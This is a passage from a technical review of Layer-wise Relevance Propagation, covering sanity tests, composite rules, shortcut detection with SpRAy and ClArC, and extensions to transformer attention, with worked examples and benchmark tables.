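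Smoothing strongly raised the gradient methods' SSIM scores, which made them look worse, but barely changed the z+ rule's scores. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim about the direction of the bias, but about nine tenths of the gap remained. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or averaging 50 copies does not remove enough noise.

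The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevances of each heatmap into bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is low if most pixels have similar relevances and high if they are spread over many bins. After randomising all layers, the test computes the relative increase,

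$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

If 90% of the pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The entropy of a heatmap that was noisy from the start has little room to increase, so noise no longer guarantees a good score.

However, the entropy does not depend on where the relevance lies. If randomisation moved all of it from the fish to the lake without changing the distribution of relevance values, the score would be zero. The test also assumes that a random network should have a less orderly heatmap, which the one-filter example makes doubtful.

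Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks. No method, including LRP, was consistently the best, and none of the heatmaps became as disordered as random values.

Researchers still use the original version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised an image model's weights from the top layer down and measured absolute correlations, which fell sharply after the classification layer and then levelled off.

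### What failing and passing establish

Failing a weight-randomisation test is informative only if randomisation changed the network's scores. If the scores changed but the heatmap didn't, even with signed relevances, the rule has probably missed something that affects the score. The ResNet-34 experiment shows why the scores need checking first.

Sixt and colleagues also measured rank collapse in trained networks without changing any weights, so the case against using the z+ rule in every layer above the first does not depend on random weights. Binder and colleagues' argument about preserved activations does not explain that result. The VGG-16 experiment provides no comparable evidence for LRP-γ mixed with other rules. The stable heatmaps from that combination could be due to the rule, the network or both.

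Passing a weight-randomisation test shows only that the weights affect the heatmap. LRP-0 passes, but gradient times input, which is equivalent to it on ReLU networks, did poorly in Blücher and colleagues' removal test. In the 2023 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, and combining it with other evaluations. The test can therefore help to reject a propagation rule, but it can't show which of two passing rules is more faithful.

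## Different rules for different layers, from 2019

LRP-0 gives noisy heatmaps that depend on the class when it is used in every layer of a deep network, while the z+ rule gives smooth heatmaps that barely depend on the class. A composite assigns different rules to different layers to get some of the advantages of both. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that researchers had gradually started using composites because the heatmaps looked better, and that nobody had measured whether they were better.

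### LRP-γ

One way to move between the two rules is to strengthen the positive weights by an adjustable amount. LRP-γ, which dates from 2019, multiplies every positive weight by $1+\gamma$ before it divides the relevance:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

The rule runs from LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ towards the z+ rule, because negative contributions matter less and less as $\gamma$ grows.

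With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions to the output in the small network change from 3 and −1 to 6 and −1, so $h_1$ gets $\tfrac65 \times 2 = 2.4$ and $h_2$ gets −0.4. The contributions to $h_1$ become 4 and −1, which splits its relevance into 3.2 for $x_1$ and −0.8 for $x_2$. The contributions to $h_2$ become −1 and 4, which gives 0.13 for $x_1$ and −0.53 for $x_2$. The totals are 3.33 for $x_1$ and −1.33 for $x_2$. With $\gamma = 10$ they are 2.16 and −0.16, close to the 2 and 0 that the z+ rule gives.

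LRP-γ also keeps messages from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of 1.01 and −1, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$ gives messages of 1.98 and −0.98 instead of 101 and −100. For an active neuron without a bias, the absolute values of the messages always sum to less than $1 + 2/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance. This factor is 3 for $\gamma = 1$ and 9 for $\gamma = 0.25$.

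*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger $\gamma$, especially in the lower layers, makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values. But $\gamma$ can be too large. For the small network, whose Shapley values are 5 and −3, LRP-γ gives 5.03 and −3.03 with $\gamma = 0.25$ but overshoots with $\gamma = 1$.

### A recipe for VGG-16

Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a programming guide that he updated in 2019, applies a recipe that he had worked out with four other developers of LRP. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues give reasons for the choices:

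| Layers of VGG-16 | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers at the top | LRP-0 | It follows the function closely, and so few layers add little noise |
| Last six convolutional layers | LRP-ε | It removes relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory |
| Six convolutional layers below them | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | The effect of single pixels is hard to separate here, so the rule favours positive contributions and spreads relevance over groups of pixels |
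| First convolutional layer | zB rule | It takes account of the range of pixel values |

The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's weighted sums, so it adapts to each layer's scale. The backward pass treats max pooling as average pooling.

Samek and colleagues also defend the order with deep Taylor decomposition. LRP-0 uses the origin as its root point, while the other rules use root points closer to the actual activations. For example, for $h_1$ at the input (1, 2), LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$ uses (0.33, 1.33). Sixt and Landgraf's critique applies to this argument too, so the support for the recipe has to come from tests.

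The recipe is easy to program because LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ share the same four steps. At each layer, the program computes the weighted sums with the modified weights, adding $\varepsilon$ where needed. It divides each neuron's relevance by that neuron's sum, sends the quotients back through the same weights, and multiplies the results by the lower layer's activations. The third step is an ordinary gradient computation, which deep learning software already provides for convolutions.

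Montavon demonstrates the recipe on a street scene with a castle. VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.0 and "church" 9.5. The castle's outline has positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left have negative relevance, which the z+ rule would not show.

The recipe is meant for image networks. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes that LRP-ε with a small $\varepsilon$ works well without a composite for convolutional networks that process text.

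### The flat rule

Some composites use the flat rule in the first layer instead of the zB rule. It divides a neuron's relevance equally among its $n_k$ inputs, whatever their values and weights:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{n_k}\,R_k.$$

The flat rule gives every pixel in the patch that a neuron receives the same share of its relevance. Unlike with LRP-0, it makes no difference whether the software codes black as 0 or as −1, but the equal shares also remove detail. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that heatmaps get coarser as the rule is used in more of the lower layers, until they show only roughly where the object is.

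The small network shows what different combinations do:

| Rule at the output | Rule at the hidden neurons | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 7 | −5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| LRP-0 | z+ rule | 3 | −1 |
| z+ rule | z+ rule | 2 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | flat rule | 1 | 1 |

Using LRP-0 at the output is enough to restore the negative sign of $x_2$'s relevance, because $h_2$ then keeps its relevance of −1. The flat rule fails here because both hidden neurons receive both inputs. In an image network, each first-layer neuron receives only a small patch, so the relevance stays near the right place.

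### Merging batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a similar scale during training. After training, such a layer only shifts and rescales each weighted sum:

$$y_k = g_k\,\frac{z_k - m_k}{s_k} + c_k,$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are a mean and a standard deviation recorded during training, and $g_k$ and $c_k$ are learned constants. If the layer directly follows a convolution, the two can become one layer with the weights and biases

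$$w'_{jk} = \frac{g_k}{s_k}\,w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = \frac{g_k}{s_k}\,(b_k - m_k) + c_k.$$

The merged network computes the same function. Samek and colleagues recommend merging after training and before running LRP, so that LRP applies its propagation rules only to the layers they were designed for.

Without merging, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently can assign relevance to the wrong input. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −3 to a weighted sum of −2, and batch normalisation multiplies the sum by −1, which gives an output of 2. The second input raised the output and the first lowered it. If LRP first passes the relevance back to the sum and then applies the z+ rule to the original weights, the first input receives all the relevance. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 3, so the z+ rule assigns all the relevance to the second input. LRP-0 gives the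 same relevances with or without merging if it keeps the shifts in its denominators, because it then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested LRP with and without merging on a network that answers questions about pictures, and merging did not make the heatmaps more accurate.

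### Relevance inside the bounding box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites by measuring how much relevance falls on the object. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box and $R_{\text{tot}}$ the positive relevance in the whole image, with $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ for the corresponding areas. The two scores are

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu\,\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

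If half the relevance falls in a box that covers a quarter of the image, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\mu_w$ is 2. A uniform heatmap has a $\mu_w$ of 1. The weighted score gives more influence to small objects, which are harder to localize.

They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which show several classes. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. The composites used LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule at the input.

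| Rules | PASCAL, $\mu_w$ | PASCAL, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, β = 1, flat | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1, β = 0, flat | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
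| α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Uniform heatmap | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

On PASCAL, every composite beats any rule used alone on both scores. Composites should help most there, because a heatmap that ignores the class also marks the other objects in the image. LRP-0 beats both LRP-αβ settings on PASCAL but falls behind them on ImageNet, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to noise in the deeper VGG-16.

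The ImageNet result is weaker than their summary suggests. LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ in every layer does better than three of the four composites on the unweighted score. Guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the class or the weights, scores 0.710, just behind the best composite.

The test also assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the background with the mean colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the same area of background, especially when the object was small. This supports the assumption on average, but where a network does use blue sky as evidence for "aeroplane", a faithful heatmap scores lower on the test.

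### Questions with a known answer region

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, reduces this problem by using computer-generated scenes. Its 10,000 images show 3 to 10 shapes of different colours, sizes and materials on a plain grey surface. Each image comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the program that generates the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or relating objects.

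Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which combines features from pairs of image positions with an encoding of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance on the target object. For rank accuracy, if the object covers $K$ pixels, they took the $K$ most relevant pixels and counted what share of them lay on it. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

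| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with zB at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

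Integrated gradients put as little relevance on the background as LRP did, but more on the wrong objects. The methods ranked in largely the same order on complex questions. LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network was almost certain of its answer, so the network's uncertainty may explain part of the shortfall in accuracy.

Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave results equal to or slightly worse than the best LRP setting, which was not a composite of the kind Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend. Using LRP-ε in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer did very poorly.

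Arras and colleagues take the strong scores as evidence that rank collapse does little harm in a network of 12 layers. I don't think the benchmark can show that, because it only uses heatmaps for the answer the network gave. Even the z+ rule produces a different heatmap for a different question, because the question changes the network's activations. A rule that ignores the class would fail if its heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber" were compared on the same question, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison. It also makes all relevances positive before scoring, so a method gets no credit for identifying evidence against an answer.

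Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could also recognise a shape by its shadow, which lies outside the target region. They therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object, and the scores barely changed.

### Tuning the settings

Choosing one of five rules for each layer of a 16-layer network allows more than 150 billion different composites, even before anyone sets a value for $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$. Montavon uses $\gamma = 0.1$ for a digit network and 0.25 for VGG-16, while Binder and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from layer to layer. Someone who keeps trying settings until the heatmap looks right may get one that reflects their own expectations.

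Arras and colleagues say that an ideal method would have no free parameters. Their comparison shows that tuning can matter a lot, for other methods as well as LRP. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with the mean colour as its reference but only 0.27 with black. The researchers used the benchmark's simple questions to pick the best variant of each method and the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. The published ranking therefore compares methods with their best settings, and a user without ground truth may get worse results.

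Automatic search selects rules by a score instead of the user's visual judgement. *EVO-LRP* uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the rules' parameters and improve measures such as faithfulness. This makes the choice reproducible, but the selected rules also reflect the score's weaknesses. For example, a search that uses pixel flipping with a grey fill-in may find rules that suit grey fill-ins. A fair test needs new images and preferably a different kind of measurement.

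The simpler safeguard is to fix a composite before looking at any heatmaps, which software makes easy. Zennit, a Python package, includes a composite called EpsilonGammaBox, which uses the zB rule at the input and requires the lowest and highest pixel values. An older Zennit tutorial shows EpsilonPlusFlat, which combines LRP-ε, the z+ rule and the flat rule. Julia-XAI's *Assigning LRP Rules to Layers* assigns nearly the same rules by layer type, with the z+ rule for convolutions, LRP-ε for fully connected layers and the flat rule for the first layer. A preset stops users from adjusting the rules image by image, but it can still be a poor fit for a new network, as with the Relation Network.

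## Finding and correcting shortcuts by clustering heatmaps, from 2019

A heatmap can show that a model made a correct prediction for a bad reason. The best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises an image's local textures in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to that list.

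The two models seemed equally good at detecting horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. In the heatmaps for one photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The average heatmap for the horse class was bright in the same corner, so the pattern was not limited to that photograph.

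Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the finding by editing pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag from a horse picture, but did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The deep network's prediction barely changed when they removed the tag. This is better evidence than the network's heatmap, because they used LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in every layer, and heatmaps made with that setting may barely depend on the class.

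About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag, so the shortcut raised the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which is impractical for thousands of images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups, so a person only has to inspect a few examples from each group.

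It starts by computing an LRP heatmap for every image of the class and shrinking each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links every heatmap to the $k$ others that are most similar to it, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of images. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. With $W$ for the matrix of these numbers and $D$ for a diagonal matrix that contains the number of links of each heatmap, the graph Laplacian is

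$$L = D - W, \qquad d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}.$$

The number of groups can be found from the eigenvalues of $L$, which are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lu = \lambda u$ has a nonzero solution $u$. Exactly one eigenvalue is zero for each group that has no links to the rest. Suppose the first of four heatmaps is linked only to the second, and the third only to the fourth, each with a weight of 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If we link the second and third heatmaps with a weight of 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for this "eigengap" in real data, where groups are rarely completely separate. They use a normalised version of $L$ so that they can compare classes of different sizes.

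Finally, an ordinary clustering algorithm uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. A person then looks at the groups and decides whether each strategy makes sense. A two-dimensional map of the heatmaps can help but isn't essential.

Clustering the photographs themselves would not reveal the same shortcuts. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse pictures, the groups reflected colour and composition. A small tag can dominate the heatmaps of two photographs but hardly affects how similar the photographs are.

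### Tags, hurdles and blue borders

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with one group for portrait pictures and one for landscape. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group.

The tag was already known by then, so the more impressive result is a shortcut in the deep network that nobody had noticed, even after inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. In a small group of "aeroplane" pictures, much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The network accepted only square images, so the software had filled the space above and below each photograph by copying its edge pixels. When the aeroplane was in flight, this usually added plain blue strips.

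Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this explanation by making the images square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. When they padded pictures of other things, plain strips raised the "aeroplane" score more at the top and bottom than at the sides, as the heatmaps had suggested. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself and used the border as an additional cue.

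They also applied LRP to networks that play Atari games. In *Video Pinball*, the heatmaps of a high-scoring network did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball onto a scoring switch and nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. Whether this is a fault depends on what the network is for. The strategy maximises the score, as the network was trained to do, but a real pinball machine would tilt and end the game.

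### Planted shortcuts

The PASCAL results show that SpRAy can find shortcuts, but they don't show how many it misses. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues tested this with shortcuts they had planted.

They first tried to find shortcuts without heatmaps. They put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, trained a network, and searched its activations for outliers. This hardly did better than chance at finding the pictures with the patch. The same search worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled them "aeroplane". Those pictures stand out because the patch is the only reason for their label, whereas the network still responds to a real aeroplane with a patch as an aeroplane.

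The test of SpRAy used ten versions of MNIST. In each version, a fifth of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour and all other examples were white. A network was trained on each version and then tested on a validation set in which every digit was coloured. A network that had learned the shortcut should mistake other digits for the digit coloured in training.

| Coloured digit | Did the network use the colour? | Did SpRAy separate the coloured examples? |
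|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | strongly, accuracy below 30% | yes |
| 1 | comparatively little | yes |
| 2, 4 | barely or not at all | no |
| 8 | fairly often | no |

The networks were 98 to 99% accurate on clean digits, so the ordinary test score would not have revealed the shortcuts. SpRAy missed the shortcut for the digit 8, even though that network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. The test was also quite favourable to SpRAy, because Anders and colleagues knew that colour mattered and so kept the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separate. Researchers often add up the channels before displaying a heatmap, which could hide a colour shortcut.

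### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

ImageNet has too many classes for someone to study each set of eigenvalues. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into groups. Let $x$ be the position of a heatmap in the space of the eigenvectors, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $c_k$ and $\mu$ the mean of all heatmaps. The spread within clusters and the spread between them are

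$$S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x \in c_k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top.$$

Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the spread between clusters is largest relative to the spread within them. The class's score $\tau$ is the resulting separability, averaged over several clusterings.

The method's developers checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A high $\tau$ was a strong sign of an artefact, but even some of the lowest-ranked classes had one. The developers decided what counted as an artefact from their own understanding of the pictures.

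The artefacts included watermarks on garbage trucks and cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequins wearing stoles (a kind of shawl). Many of the "laptop" pictures showed the same computer-generated lid from the same angle with different patterns on it.

A person has to make the final decision because the eigenvalues don't distinguish a valid strategy from a shortcut. For the class "swimming trunks", the two of 32 clusters that stood out most contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks.

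### Removing a direction

A shortcut can be corrected by deleting the affected images and retraining, but this also discards whatever else the network could have learned from them. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives under the name class artefact compensation (ClArC). Both start with SpRAy's labels for which images contain the artefact. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of these images at some layer from those of clean images. Its weight vector $v$, scaled to length 1, is the estimated direction of the artefact.

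Projective ClArC needs no retraining. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations $a$ by

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

where $z$ is the mean activation of clean images. The first term removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, and the second puts the clean average in its place.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds only to a watermark and one that responds only to fur. Let $z = (0, 2)$. If $v = (1, 0)$, an image with activations (5, 4) becomes (0, 4), which removes the watermark and keeps the fur. But if the estimated direction is wrong, the projection can also damage valid features. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a clean image with activations (0, 4) becomes (−0.96, 2.72) and loses about a third of its response to fur.

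Augmentative ClArC instead adds the artefact to images of all classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates any one class. The artefact can be a watermark pasted into the images, which is easier than removing one because removal requires knowing what was underneath. It can also be the direction $v$ in a hidden layer, in which case $z$ is the mean of the images with the artefact, and only the layers above are retrained.

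### Accuracy before and after

A successful correction can lower the ordinary test score, because the shortcut helps on test images that contain it. Anders and colleagues therefore added the artefact to every test image and measured how well the network performed.

On coloured MNIST, the original networks were about 99% accurate on the normal test set, but some fell to 10% when every digit was coloured. After augmentative ClArC, all the networks performed almost as well on coloured digits as on normal ones. In this test, the experimenters knew the exact artefact and could add it perfectly.

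On 100 classes of ImageNet, the benefit varied by artefact. VGG-16 after ten rounds of augmentative ClArC was compared with a copy that had the same additional training without the artefact. With a jigsaw pattern pasted over every test picture, the uncorrected copy's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network reached about 50%. The corrected network also did clearly better with Chinese characters from the "carton" pictures and slightly better with the mannequin's head, but gained little or nothing with the watermark on garbage trucks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not visibly decline.

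A mannequin's head can't simply be pasted at a fixed position, so for complex artefacts they added $v$ to the hidden activations instead. These are the average scores for projective ClArC at the fourth layer, scaled so that the largest score for each image has an absolute value of 1:

| | Correct class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, normal images | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Original network, mannequin direction added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
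| Corrected network, mannequin direction added | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The second row shows that the network treats this direction as evidence for "stole". The third row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection removes whatever lies along $v$, including what the test has just added. It would do well even if $v$ had nothing to do with mannequins. Anders and colleagues recognise this problem and use LRP heatmaps to check what $v$ represents and which parts of the picture lose relevance.

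Those heatmaps also show where the corrections failed. Some "stole" pictures have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person in the same blue stole, so the linear classifier could not separate the corners from the stole. Projection at the fourth layer reduced the relevance of the corners as intended, but at the tenth layer it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole. For a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, augmentative ClArC improved the accuracy score but did not remove all of the pattern's relevance.

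### Medical images and models without labels

Anders and colleagues also applied the projection to a network that classifies skin lesions, using the ISIC 2019 collection, where some photographs contain coloured plasters. They report that the projection made the network more robust. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe other medical shortcuts. One network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by using markers that differed between hospitals. Because pneumonia rates also differed between hospitals, the markers helped on the training data even though they were unrelated to the patients' lungs. Other networks relied on staining patterns from particular laboratories or scanners to detect cancer.

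Models trained without labels also learn shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the real anomalies. Every detector in the study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, and each did so differently. Combining the detectors reduced this reliance and improved the results, presumably because they did not all use the same shortcuts.

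*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, the study that used BiLRP, concluded that shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised models. It claims to be the first to show this, although the anomaly detection study had already demonstrated the effect for one kind of unsupervised model. Widespread shortcuts matter because many applications can build on the same unsupervised model and inherit its flaws. A developer who checks only the final classifier may not suspect that the problem began in the unsupervised model.

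### Shortcuts that clustering misses

SpRAy compares relevance at the same grid position, so it works best if the artefact stays in one place. Even the copyright tag formed two groups because portrait and landscape pictures have different shapes. A torso or a mannequin's head can be anywhere in the picture, so two heatmaps may differ even though the network used the same shortcut. Anders and colleagues partly avoid this problem by clustering relevances from hidden layers, where the network's response depends less on exact position. They found the torsos by clustering relevances from the fourth layer, where the "swimming trunks" groups were most distinct. But users then have to search several layers, and concepts in hidden layers are harder to recognise than a watermark.

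A shortcut that affects nearly every image in a class can also be hard to spot, because the affected images may not form a separate group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water around them, and SpRAy found only one or two loosely separated groups for that class. The average heatmap showed the problem more directly, with most of the relevance at the bottom of the picture.

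Delzer and Bender tested how much these weaknesses matter for correction. They used small artificial and real data sets in which the shortcut almost always occurred with one class. They compared projective ClArC and a later variant, which penalises sensitivity to $v$ during training, with several other methods. If a method required labels showing which images contained the shortcut, they ran it twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

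Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but SpRAy did poorly with complex features and very rare groups. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It adds slightly altered images to the training data and doesn't need these labels. The validation data contained the same shortcut as the training data and very few images without it, so it was unreliable for choosing settings or even for telling which corrected model was best.

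## Attention, softmax and layer normalisation in transformers, from 2021

Most of the networks discussed so far combine weighted sums with simple activation functions. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, also multiply computed values together, apply a softmax in the middle of the network and divide by quantities that depend on the input. Several groups have proposed LRP rules for these operations since 2021. The rules differ mainly in how they treat attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information from different parts of the input. Some send relevance only to the information that attention collects, while others also send it to the computation that determines where that information comes from.

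### Inside a transformer block

A transformer represents each token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image, as a list of numbers. Every block multiplies these numbers by learned weights to get a query, a key and a value for each token. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, attention computes

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV.$$

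Each row of $Z$ contains one token's logits, which measure how well its query matches every key. The softmax turns them into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. A block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. It adds the result to the token's previous vector through a skip connection, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

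Layer normalisation keeps the numbers on a similar scale between these steps:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of one token's numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A learned scale and shift follow.

LRP-ε covers the linear layers and the additions. An activation function with a single input passes all its relevance to that input. The remaining operations need new rules.

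### Three operations that break the old rules

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, which gives 2. The derivative is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value. Gradient times input therefore assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, although the product is only 2.

Layer normalisation has the opposite problem, because gradient times input sums to zero for every output, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. This happens because multiplying all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. For example, the inputs (1, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (−1, 1), and doubling them to (2, 6) gives the same result. With only two inputs, both derivatives are also zero, so neither input gets any relevance. If we hold the standard deviation fixed at 1, the second output becomes $0.5x_2 - 0.5x_1$. The first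 input then gets a relevance of −0.5 and the second gets 1.5, which sum to the output of 1.

The softmax complicates relevance propagation because it gives a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a hidden bias. For example, two logits of 0 produce weights of 0.5 and 0.5, although neither logit contributed anything to them.

Some early versions of LRP for attention still enforced conservation at the softmax, either by passing each weight's relevance straight to its logit or by spreading the hidden bias evenly over the logits. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can produce enormous relevances. A logit of zero can receive relevance, and the next step of LRP-ε then divides by the tiny stabiliser alone. For example, if the logit is the sum of 1 and −1, its relevance is 1 and the stabiliser is $10^{-6}$, the two terms receive relevances of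 a million and minus a million. When a language model answered a question about Mount Everest, both versions gave relevances between about $-10^{15}$ and $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

### Attention weighted by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf avoided part of the problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). They use LRP to get relevances for the attention weights, but they don't propagate relevance all the way to the input. Instead they combine the attention layers by matrix multiplication. For block $b$, let $R_b$ contain the relevances of the attention weights and $\nabla A_b$ the derivatives of the class score with respect to them. The method computes

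$$\bar A_b = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_b \odot R_b)^+\big], \qquad C_b = (I + \bar A_b)\,C_{b-1}, \qquad C_0 = I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. The entries of the last $C_b$ show how strongly each output token depends on each input token. The gradient makes the result depend on the class, which attention weights alone do not.

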